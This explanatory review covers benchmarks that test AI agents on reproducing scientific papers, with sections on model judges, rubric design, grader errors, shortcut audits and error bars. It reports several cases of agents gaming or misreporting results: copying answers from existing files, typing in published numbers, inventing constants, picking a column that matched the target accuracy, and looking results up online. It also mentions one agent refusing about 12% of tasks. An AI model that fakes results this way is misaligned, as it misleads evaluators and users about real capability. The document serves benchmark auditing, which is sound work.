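Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench attempt by hand, so the researchers used a model to grade attempts instead. They built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to measure how well it grades. They graded every criterion themselves for partial reproductions of five papers, then compared the model's marks with their own.

The researchers summarise the comparison with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of true passes that the judge finds). OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking and 1 for a perfect judge. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66, so they chose o3-mini.

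The judge also had an accuracy of 83%, so it misjudged 17% of criteria. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often in both directions and all criteria have the same weight. If an attempt truly satisfies 20% of them, the judge passes 83% of those and 17% of the rest, giving it a score of about 30%. An attempt that satisfies 80% scores about 70%. The true gap of 60 points shrinks to about 40, and even a perfect attempt scores only 83%.

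The real judge can't have wrongly passed 17% of failed criteria on weak attempts, because one agent averaged only 2.6% on PaperBench. For that agent, the rate must have been about 3% or less. The judge's error rate therefore depends on the attempts it grades, so a rate measured on the five JudgeEval papers may not apply to a much better agent.

The judge's reliability also depends on the type of criterion. Its F1 score was 0.94 for matching results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code development. This makes sense, because comparing a number in a file with a number in a paper is easier than finding a mistake by reading code. The judge is least reliable on the code development criteria, which carry the most weight and are the only ones Code-Dev uses.

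Averaging over hundreds of criteria cancels random mistakes, but some mistakes affect many criteria at once. When a submission is too long for the judge to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. If it ranks an important file too low, it may wrongly fail the submission on every criterion that depends on that file.

### Scores near 60% with few complete reproductions

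*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to other sciences. Its 93 tasks cover areas such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics, and many of the tasks require specialised simulation software. Experts wrote 3,168 criteria for them. As in PaperBench, the grader reruns each submission on a clean system, and only files produced by the rerun count as evidence.

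The researchers report two numbers for each agent. The partial score is the average share of the rubric's weight that the agent earned. The full rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earned more than 90% of that weight. The table shows five of the ten agents.

| Agent | Partial score | Full rate | Tasks above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.08% | 13.98% | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 58.17% | 12.90% | 12 |
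| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 52.52% | 7.53% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code | 46.76% | 5.38% | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 40.78% | 7.53% | 7 |

Fable 5.1 refused almost 12% of the tasks, and the table uses Opus 5's attempts for those. Qwen3.8-Max has a higher partial score than GLM-5.3 but a lower full rate, although the full rates differ by only two tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent scored above 90%.

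The agents lost most of their points in the last stage, validation, which covers analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra earned about 73% of the credit for setting up the scientific model and 69% for running it, but 53% for validation. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts earned at least 80% for both earlier stages, but only 53 of those scored above 90% overall.

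GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% on one task about a smartphone with eight antennas. It earned this credit because its simulations ran properly and matched several secondary properties of the design, but they did not reproduce the central result, that the antennas reflect little of the signal at their operating frequency.

The full rate can also hide such a failure. The median task has 38 criteria. If they had equal weights, an attempt could miss three, including the central claim, and still count as a full reproduction. The real weights are unequal, so whether this can happen depends on how much weight the experts gave that claim.

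#### PRBench

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) bases most of an agent's score on the final numbers. It has 30 physics tasks contributed by research groups at Peking University. An agent gets a paper and instructions, writes the simulation from scratch, and saves its results as tables of numbers, which avoids the problems of judging images. A grading agent compares these tables with results that experts obtained by reproducing the paper.

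The best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex scaffold:

| Part of the score | Weight | Result | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 0.05 | 78% | 3.9 |
| Correct code | 0.30 | 43% | 12.9 |
| Accurate data | 0.60 | 21% | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 0.05 | 92% | 4.6 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 34.0 |

With equal weights, the same runs would have scored 58.5%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's partial score on PaperBenchX. Totals from two rubrics are therefore comparable only if the rubrics use comparable weights.

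Qiu and colleagues count a run as a complete success only if it scores above 90% on all four parts. None of the six agents achieved this on any task. These were models from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Requiring a minimum score on every part prevents an agent from making up for wrong data with good documentation. In one task, the agent had to calculate properties of atomic nuclei with a set of interdependent equations, but it solved a much simpler equation instead. Its total binding energies and nuclear sizes were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of 0.5 million. A benchmark that checked only binding energies and sizes would have passed the wrong method.

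### For and against rubrics

Partial credit can distinguish between agents that all-or-nothing scoring would rank equally. All six agents in PRBench had a complete-success rate of zero, but their overall scores ranged from about 18% to 34%. A developer who saw only the complete-success rates could not tell whether a new version of an agent was any better.

Separate scores also help locate a fault. In one PRBench task, the agent's code had the right structure but left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, in one term, which made every value in an important output invalid. In another, the agent failed to get a simulation of a quantum system working and drew the figures from decay curves with made-up constants. The final data were useless in both cases, but the first attempt may need a one-line correction, while the second needs a working simulation.

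The main objection to weighted rubrics is that the weights are a matter of judgement. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. Even if a paper's author has approved the weights as reasonable, a score of 50% may not mean that the agent has reproduced half of the paper.

Rubrics also score dependent steps separately. Code has to exist before it can run, and has to run before it can produce a result, so one correct component can earn credit three times. But the early steps may be worth little if the last one fails. PaperBench's rubrics list earlier steps first but don't specify which later steps depend on them. The researchers suggest that a future version could map these dependencies.

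A benchmark can avoid part of this dispute by publishing both a partial score and the share of complete successes, as PaperBenchX does. Both come from the same marks, so the second number requires no extra marking. Both still depend on the judge, and one judge may be stricter than another.

### When two judges disagree

Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. In their benchmark, agents work through the stages of replicating claims from 39 social and behavioural science papers: they extract details from the paper, look for new data, plan the analysis, run it and interpret the output. For most of the 3,128 checkpoints, a model judge compares the agent's written answer with what human replicators or annotators wrote.

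Three people with research experience graded the same 128 checkpoints from the planning, execution and interpretation stages. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.591, which means they disagreed about 41% as much as they would have if the same grades had been distributed at random. The researchers call this moderate agreement.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 also graded the checkpoints. The correlation with the human grades was 0.659 for GPT-4o and 0.525 for GPT-5. The correlation between the two models' grades was 0.403.

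That correlation between the two judges is low, but it is close to the 0.35 expected if their mistakes are unrelated (0.659 × 0.525, the product of their correlations with the human grades). If their mistakes are unrelated, combining their grades should help. Averaging the grades, after putting both on the same scale, would give a correlation with the human grades of about 0.71, higher than either model's alone.

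The choice of judge also changed which agent ranked first. The table shows scores for the interpretation stage, in which the agent must explain what its results mean for the claim. The last column shows how often the agent's final verdict on the claim matched the human replicators' verdict, a comparison that a program can make without a judge.

| Agent's model | Score from GPT-4o | Score from GPT-5 | Correct verdicts |
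|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.5% | 72.1% | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 77.4% | 30 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.0% | 73.6% | 19 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 53.4% | 24 of 39 |

With GPT-4o as judge, o3 scores higher than GPT-5, but with GPT-5 as judge, GPT-5 ranks first and o3 falls to third. GPT-5 may favor answers from its own family of models, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini lose the fewest points when it replaces GPT-4o as judge. But it may also apply a stricter standard that those two models happen to meet more often. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

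Neither judge's scores reliably predict whether an agent reaches the correct verdict. GPT-5-mini scored 87.0% for interpretation with one judge and 73.6% with the other, but its verdict was correct for only 19 of 39 claims, no better than tossing a coin. The verdict is only one of 13 items graded at this stage, so an agent that describes its output well can score highly even if it draws the wrong conclusion.

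The judges differed much less about execution than about planning. Questions about execution are more concrete, such as whether the code ran. For execution, the GPT-5 agent scored 95.1% from one judge and 94.3% from the other, and o3 scored 95.2% and 88.4%. For planning, o3 scored 83.8% from the first judge and 54.2% from the second. A benchmark can therefore make its scores depend less on the judge by asking about specific events instead of general quality.

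Nguyen and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their main judge because its grades matched human grades more closely. Benchmark builders have to check each judge against human grades before they adopt it, because a newer or more capable model is not necessarily a better grader.

### Agreement on success, disagreement on partial success

In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a five-point scale instead of a tree of criteria. Their benchmark, AutoMat, has 85 claims from ten papers. A model judge compares the agent's files and logs with reproduction steps written by experts, then gives an overall score from 1 (failed) to 5 (fully reproduced). A score of 4 or 5 counts as a success. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims.

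To test the judge, the researchers had experts score 40 attempts without seeing the judge's scores. Each expert was an author of the paper being reproduced. They report that agreement between the judge and the experts, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.69. This measure penalises a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference.

The judge and the experts gave the same score to 31 of the 40 attempts, and they agreed on whether the attempt succeeded in 38. The experts counted 15 successes, and the judge counted 13 of those 15.

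Most of the disagreement between the experts and the judge was about partial success. The experts gave 16 attempts a 3, for "partially reproduced", and the judge gave five of those a 1. In later discussions, the experts explained that materials scientists often give credit for recovering the core of a method, because they know how hard the rest can be. The judge followed the written scale more strictly. Neither approach is clearly wrong, because they give different weight to unfinished work. In this small sample, the choice of judge affects the average score much more than the success rate.

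#### Deciding what the output means

Some of AutoMat's tasks supply the final simulation output, so the agent mainly has to analyse it and decide whether it supports the claim. The five agents succeeded on only 36% to 45% of these tasks. On tasks where they received the code, models or data but had to run the work themselves, they succeeded on 37% to 71%.

The comparison shows that running the simulation is not the only obstacle. It doesn't show that interpreting output is harder than producing it, because these are different claims. A strict judge probably doesn't explain the low success rates. In the comparison with experts, 12 of the 40 attempts were of this kind, and the judge gave the same score as the expert on 11 of them.

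An overall score can also hide a mistake that the judge has noticed. One claim to be reproduced was that a neural network for predicting the structure of metal alloys has an accuracy of about 0.89 on test samples between 1,250 and 1,450 degrees. The agent did not know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature. It tried several ranges of values in a plausible-looking column and kept the range that gave an accuracy closest to the published figure. It got 0.8894, but from the wrong column.

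The judge gave the attempt 5 out of 5 for accurate results and for execution, 4 for completeness, 3 for following the method and 2 for scientific rigour. The overall score was 4, so it counted as a success. The agent had found a set of samples on which the network was about 89% accurate, but it had not shown that this accuracy holds in the temperature range the claim is about. The attempt would have failed under a rule like PRBench's, which sets a minimum for every part.

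### Rating the paper instead of the attempt

In *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent is the judge. It gets a social-science paper, its data and code, and a list of the main findings, and rates how reproducible the paper is on a scale from 1 to 4. The correct rating comes from a published report by people who tried to reproduce the paper.

| Rating | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
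| 1 | The main findings can't be reproduced | 20 |
| 2 | The code contains minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | There are minor errors in how the paper reports its results | 8 |
| 4 | The main findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

One paper received a 3 because it printed 3.9 where the correct value was 3.848. The value had apparently been rounded to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

The best of three existing agents gave the correct rating for 21.4% of the papers. REPRO-Agent, an improved agent that Hu and colleagues built, reached 36.6%. Both did worse than an agent that always answered 4, which would be right 43% of the time because 48 of the 112 papers have that rating. Hu and colleagues compare their results with the 25% expected from choosing among the four ratings at random.

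Counting exact matches also ignores the order of the ratings. Calling an irreproducible paper fully reproducible is a worse mistake than confusing a 3 with a 4, but both count as one wrong answer. A benchmark could instead measure how far each answer is from the correct rating. By that measure, always answering 3 is better than always answering 4, with an average error of 1.11 points rather than 1.25, even though 3 is the correct rating for only eight papers. The weighted kappa that Huang and colleagues use would give both strategies a score of zero, because an answer that never changes contains no information about the paper.

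The steps on the scale are also not equally important. A rating of 1 means the main findings fail. They hold at every other rating, and 2 and 3 differ only in the kind of minor error. A journal editor would mostly want to know whether the main findings hold. An agent that declared every paper's main findings reproducible would be right for 92 of the 112 papers, or 82%, but would miss all 20 papers whose main findings fail.

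## How do graders fail correct work and pass work that reproduced nothing?

The CORE-Bench team ran each paper's code three times before releasing the benchmark, but still had to correct it twice. In December 2025, they found that the grader was marking correct answers as wrong. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had also identified tasks that an agent could pass without reproducing anything.

### How 78% became 95%

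The first correction began when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, submitted a setup that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. It scored 78% on the Hard level, but Carlini pointed out that some of the failures were grading errors. After three days of checking, the team raised the score to 95% and announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

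According to the announcement, the team graded eight answers as correct after checking them, removed one task, and was left with two failures. These counts don't obviously add up. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, which match 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. The agent therefore started with ten failures. If the removed task had been one of them, regrading eight of the other nine would have left one failure instead of two. There are two ways to get from 35 passes to 42:

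- The agent originally passed the removed task. Taking it out leaves 34 passes, and the eight regraded answers bring the total to 42.
- The agent originally failed the removed task, and only seven of the eight answers changed from fail to pass, because the grader had already passed the other one.

Neither page specifies which is right. If the first is right, the original score included a false pass, because the removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

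The team attributes the false fails to the rule that required an exact match whenever the three original runs agreed, and to questions that had more than one reasonable interpretation. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the builders had not expected, and the grader rejected the answer.

These errors had gone unnoticed for over a year because weaker agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. The grader wrongly failed seven or eight of Opus 4.5's 42 correct attempts, or 17% to 19%. At the same rate, it would have wrongly failed only one or two attempts by an agent that correctly reproduced nine papers, about the best result in 2024. Most of that agent's failures would have been real, so nobody would have had much reason to suspect the grader.

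Regrading one agent also makes it harder to compare with the others. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, has only an automatic score, and the grader may have marked some of its correct answers wrong too. It is fairer to compare the automatic scores, which are 77.8% for Opus 4.5 and 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

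### Fifteen tasks with errors and twenty with shortcuts

Nadgir and colleagues then audited all 45 Hard-level tasks using logs from stronger agents. They ran the logs through Docent, a tool in which a language model reads logs and flags behaviour that fits a written description. They also read the logs of every failed or flagged task themselves.

| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference result | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the reference is the lowest |
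| Faulty or vague question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which one |
| Grading error | 7 | The agent reports an unrounded value from a text file, but the reference is the rounded value in a figure |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code downloads data from a dead link |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can get the answer from a file that already exists |

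Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one problem. The researchers removed 16 of those 31 and edited the other 15, often changing only the affected question. They then added ten tasks. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, only 14 of them unchanged from the original.

#### Correct answers that could fail

One task requires a score that appears in the same plot as 0.4929241 in the title and 0.493 in the legend. Claude Opus 4.6 computed the unrounded value in three scaffolds but submitted the rounded one each time, while two other agents submitted the unrounded one. The values differ by about 0.00008, roughly 15 times the small tolerance that Nadgir and colleagues added to the grader, so they had to list both as correct.

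Another task is to report the p-value from a comparison of two groups. The paper's output contains three p-values that fit this description, and each is the same on every run. An agent that reports any of them has run the code and completed the task as written, but the original grader accepted only one. The revised grader accepts all three.

The question whose answer depends on the Python version asks for a point on a curve that shows how well a classifier detects true cases. The builders can't detect this problem by rerunning the code in the paper's own environment, because the software is the same each time.

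Three runs can also agree by chance. One question asks which line in a plot is highest at a certain step, and the builders got the same label three times. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied. If a script gives one label 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, a screening rule based on three runs would miss the variation about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), because all three runs would agree.

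#### Right answers without a reproduction

In one task, the agent must give the label of the blue line in a plot. Matplotlib draws the first line in blue by default, so an agent can guess the label from the order in which the code plots the lines, without running it.

In another task, the agent must report how many methodological arguments researchers had made to defend an original study against a replication that contradicted it. The answer is the number of rows marked "TRUE" in one column of a data file, which a one-line command can count.

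Siegel and colleagues included a hard-to-guess question in each task, but this doesn't help if the answer is already in a file the agent can read.

### Valid tasks and valid grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions a benchmark has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader indicates that the agent solved the task.

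The blue-line question violates task validity because an agent that can't run research code may still pass it. The dead link does too, because it will fail even an agent that can run the code. Rejecting 0.4929241 because the reference is 0.493 violates outcome validity. The distinction helps in choosing a repair, since a better tolerance would fix the rounding problem, but no grading rule can fix the blue-line question, where the agent's answer is correct.

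The researchers turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmarks report their results. Several of its items apply directly to reproduction:

- Keep the reference results where the agent can't reach them.
- Clear old data and other leftovers before each task.
- Freeze the environment, so that the task doesn't depend on a website that may change.
- Accept equivalent ways of writing the right answer.
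- Make the answer hard to guess.
- Provide an automatic solution that shows the task is possible.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, mostly outside scientific reproduction. They found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten. In KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, the correct answers remained in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them.

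The checklist also recommends looking for unusual results in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. This works only if the agents in the trial are good enough. Nadgir and colleagues argue that nobody could have anticipated all of CORE-Bench's problems in 2024, when agents commonly got stuck installing software before they could take a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader would reject.

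### Comparing the grade with the work

To decide what to change, Nadgir and colleagues compared each grade with what the agent had done. They checked whether the agent had followed a correct process to reproduce the paper, and whether it had then run the right final computation.

| Grade | Process | Computation | Likely explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | correct | correct | The agent succeeded | none |
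| Pass | correct | incorrect | It ran the code but took its answer from an existing file | remove the task |
| Pass | incorrect | correct | It ran only the code it needed, or wrote its own | none |
| Pass | incorrect | incorrect | It guessed or used an existing file | remove the task |
| Fail | correct | correct | The question, reference or grading rule is wrong | edit the task or the grading |
| Fail | correct | incorrect | It made a mistake in the computation | none |
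| Fail | incorrect | correct | It reported its answer incorrectly | none |
| Fail | incorrect | incorrect | It failed | none |
| Fail | impossible | impossible | The data or software is unavailable | remove the task |

If one agent copies an answer from an old file, the researchers remove or edit the task for every agent, including those that ran the code, rather than just failing that attempt. This prevents later agents from using the same shortcut, but it also discards genuine reproductions.

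The table is less clear about agents that run only part of the code. If such an agent passes, the task stays. If it fails despite a correct computation, the table attributes the failure to the agent, though the grader could also be at fault, for example because of rounding. An agent can also fail because it skipped the line that sets the random seed. Nadgir and colleagues list this as a flaw in the task, so they evidently didn't apply the table mechanically.

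### Why passes need the same review as failures

If reviewers look only at failed attempts, regrading can raise a score but never lower it, because they can change fails to passes but won't catch any false passes. Removing unsolvable tasks that the agent failed raises the score further.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts to reproduce papers, and 70 succeed. The grader wrongly fails seven of those and wrongly passes six of the other 30, so it reports a score of 69%. Reviewers who check only the failures find the seven correct attempts and raise the score to 76%. Reviewers who check everything also find the six false passes and arrive at 70%. Here, checking only the failures makes the score less accurate than not checking at all.

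τ-bench Airline tests whether agents can handle customers' requests under an airline's rules. Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without that ability. They found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some requests are impossible, and the grader treated doing nothing as the right response to them.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead looked for reasons capable agents might fail. They started with tasks that agents almost never passed, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had consistently passed only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks, so removing them was bound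 to almost double the score. The exclusions may all be justified, but a review that starts with failures gives little evidence of how many of the remaining passes are real.

For CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of all failed tasks but used a language model to choose which passes to examine, so they could have overlooked a false pass that the model missed. They also built a companion set of tasks from other fields, for which the last round of checks covered only failures. Because of those checks, they removed five of 24 tasks and regraded one. Removing the five would have raised the score of an agent that failed only those tasks from 79% to 100%.

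A better sample deliberately includes passes that look suspicious. For *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), reviewers read 75 attempts chosen to cover several kinds of result, including passes with low rubric scores and failures with high ones. They recorded possible faults in the grader, rubric or reference separately from mistakes by the agent. Hiding the grade from the reviewer also helps. Kirgis and colleagues did this when they asked language models whether an attempt at τ-bench deserved to pass.

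### Did agents use the shortcuts?

A shortcut can exist without any agent taking it. After the December correction, Opus 4.5 passed 42 of 44 tasks, and 20 of the original 45 had shortcuts. Even if it used all 20, it would still have passed 22 tasks without them. With only these shortcuts taken into account, its genuine score could have been anywhere from 50% to 95%, and only checking its logs could narrow that range.

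Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, break the question into three steps. Auditors first have to show that the benchmark made a shortcut available, then that the agent used it, and finally that the agent got credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score. To measure inflation, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets on the same task without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

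G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 tasks when old output files are present, and 15 when the builders have deleted them. The files inflate its pass rate by 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.90. Counting the tasks on which the agent copied an answer might give a much larger number, because the agent could have solved many of them without copying.

Shao and colleagues found inflation of between 0.45 and 1.00 where they could make such a comparison. An agent had exploited a shortcut in each of these cases, so the figures don't describe the average benchmark task. The researchers also audited 2,385 records of attempts on 15 benchmarks. They found evidence that the agent had used a shortcut in two thirds of the records for one benchmark, Frontier Science.

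CORE-Bench has no such paired comparison, but the scores on v1.1 suggest that strong agents don't need the shortcuts that the researchers removed. CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks, and several agents in Codex CLI passed 38 (97.4%). Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%, down from a corrected 95.5% on the old version. The drop is weak evidence that it had used shortcuts before, because ten of the tasks were new and each attempt had a 45-minute limit. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across the two Opus models were timeouts.

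Agents could also still copy published results in v1.1, since they had full access to the web. The agent mentioned earlier that did this failed only because it chose a number from a different experiment.

### Searching for copied and hard-coded numbers

Kohler and colleagues had a stronger reason to look for copying, because their agents were supposed to rebuild each paper's results without seeing them. The paper and its original code were on the same computer as the agent, outside the folder it was allowed to work in. The researchers therefore did two audits of every run.

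The first check was for forbidden access. A program extracted every file path and web address from the logs and sorted them into allowed and forbidden. A language model then read the logs for signs that the agent had opened the paper, read the original code or looked up results online. The model flagged too many cases, so the researchers inspected the serious ones by hand and reran the attempts in which they found a leak.

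The second looked for hard-coded results, which are numbers an agent types into its script instead of computing them from the data. A language model read each script and searched for reported statistics with no calculation behind them. It classified 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. The average grade on the five-point scale was 3.03 for the clean runs and 2.55 for the others.

The lower grade doesn't prove that hard-coding was harmless. Agents may have typed in numbers mainly when they were stuck, and their grades might have been even lower without those numbers. Kohler and colleagues say the comparison can't show whether hard-coding affected individual results. To find out, someone would have to remove the typed numbers and regrade the remaining results.

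The audits also complement each other. An agent that remembers a published table from its training doesn't need to open a forbidden file, so the first audit would find nothing, but the second would catch the agent if it typed the numbers in. Both audits could miss an agent that knows the target and tries different analyses until one gives the published value, because its final script would contain a real calculation and no forbidden path. This is one reason the researchers kept the results out of the agents' instructions.

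A more direct test for memory compared five papers published before August 2025, the cutoff for the models' training data, with five published after it. If agents relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newer papers. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and if the older papers happened to be harder to reproduce, that could have hidden any benefit from memory.

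### What the remedies cost

Accepting several answers to an ambiguous question is simple, but it makes guessing easier. One CORE-Bench question asks for the colour of the line with the highest value, and two plots fit the description. Nadgir and colleagues accept the colour from either plot. If there were four possible colours, a random guess would be right half the time instead of a quarter. Naming the plot in the question would avoid this, but it would give away part of the solution, because the benchmark also tests whether the agent can find the right output.

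Deleting old outputs removes many shortcuts, but the paper's code may need some of those files. Alizadeh and colleagues may have broken some code in a similar way when they removed identifying details from CORE-Bench papers. Builders can check for broken code by rerunning it after every deletion. Deletion can't help when the answer is in the input data, as with the row count, so builders have to drop or replace the question.

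Repairs also make progress harder to track. Scores of 97% on v1.1 and 78% under the original grader come from different tasks and rules. To compare them, researchers must rerun the older agents or regrade their stored answers to the tasks that both versions share.

Reviewing a benchmark requires people's time above all. *every benchmark is broken*, an essay about an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that the benchmark's tasks received an average of three hours of human review each. The benchmark's builders also had an agent try to cheat on every task, and they still acknowledge that flaws may remain. At that pace, reviewing CORE-Bench's 45 tasks would take 135 hours, not counting the time needed to read the logs of agents' attempts.

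Language models can do part of this work, but their findings depend on what they look for. In *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of tasks about gravitational waves, two language models each wrote a program to search the same work records for problems. One program reported 34 problems with evaluation and the other 78, largely because they searched for different things. OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, as broken, while human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Some tests rejected working code, and others accepted incomplete code.

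Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a model's labels against human labels on logs that the researchers did not use to write the model's instructions. They acknowledge that having a model read very long logs several times can be expensive, but argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs.

Builders can also apply several of these remedies from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, used the checklist this way. A trial with unmodified repositories exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. Each task runs in an environment built from a human-verified reproduction of the published baseline. The agent can't see the test data. A second agent computes its score with standard code, and a third reads every log for signs of cheating.

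### Should a narrow route to the right number count?

Nadgir and colleagues kept tasks that agents had passed by running only the necessary code or by writing their own. This is reasonable when a question concerns one result, and CORE-Bench's questions are about particular outputs. A researcher checking one figure would not usually run the code for all the others.

Calculating only the requested answer is sometimes more reliable than reproducing the figure it comes from. In one task, agents had to identify which group shares the most political news, according to a figure. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 calculated the group averages directly and never drew the figure. CORE-Agent with the same model drew the figure and used a vision model to read it, but the vision model named the wrong group. The agent noticed the error only after calculating the answer another way. Requiring agents to read the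 answer from a figure would have favoured the less reliable method.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent reaches the right answer matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will do elsewhere. They disagree with people who would accept any route on the grounds that "a win is a win". An agent that finds the answer in an old output file will fail on a paper without one, while identifying and running the two necessary scripts is a skill that will help with other papers.

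The row count is harder to classify. Nadgir and colleagues treat it as a shortcut because it requires only a trivial operation on an existing file. But that file contains the study's data, and the published result is itself a count. An agent that counts the rows has obtained the result from the same data with new code, which is a reimplementation, though a very easy one. It hasn't shown that it can run the paper's code, so whether it should pass depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to test that.

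One way to tell whether an agent computed its answer or copied it is to change the input data slightly and run the agent again. If the agent counts rows or runs the relevant script, its answer will change with the data, whereas a copied value will stay the same and now be wrong. The label of the blue line doesn't depend on the data, so the same answer would still be right. A question about that label therefore can't test whether an agent reproduced a result, even if the agent runs every script in the repository.

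## How much can a score on a few dozen papers tell?

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score depends on which papers the benchmark contains. CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks, so each is worth 2.6 percentage points. An agent that passes 37 tasks scores 94.9%, and one that passes 38 scores 97.4%. With 39 other papers chosen in the same way, the second agent could easily have scored lower than the first.

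The American standards institute NIST distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider set of similar questions, and points out that evaluators must calculate the two differently. A score of 37 out of 39 describes how an agent did on those 39 papers, but it is a much less certain estimate of how the agent would do on similar ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) handles this uncertainty by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a large, unseen population. An agent's true rate is then the share of that population it would pass. The calculations below cover only the error from random sampling. Benchmark builders don't draw papers at random, so the calculations leave out any bias from choosing papers that are easy to run.

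### Error bars near 100%

The usual error bar relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. If r is the observed success rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of r. Miller recommends this method for evaluations with many questions.

The formula gives an interval from 88% to 102% for 37 passes out of 39, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. For 39 out of 39, r(1 − r) is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the agent were certain to pass every similar task. The formula fails near 100% because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the observed results, and a perfect set of results has none.

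The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true rate. For each one, it calculates how much scores would vary if that rate were correct, and keeps the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 37 out of 39, the interval is centred on 90.8% and extends 7.7 points on each side, from 83% to 99%. When an agent passes all n tasks, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

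| Tasks passed | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 37 of 39 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% |
| 39 of 39 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| 19 of 19 | 100% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Two agents tested by Nadgir and colleagues passed all 19 tasks in CORE-Bench OOD, the companion set from other fields. The last row shows the result for both agents on the missing-data tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench, where each scored ten out of ten. That score is compatible with a true success rate of 72%, and an agent with that rate would wrongly report a number for more than one in four missing datasets.

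In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a reply to Miller and others, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the smaller evaluations also fell short. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, did badly too, and they have no width when every answer is correct because every resample is then also a perfect score.

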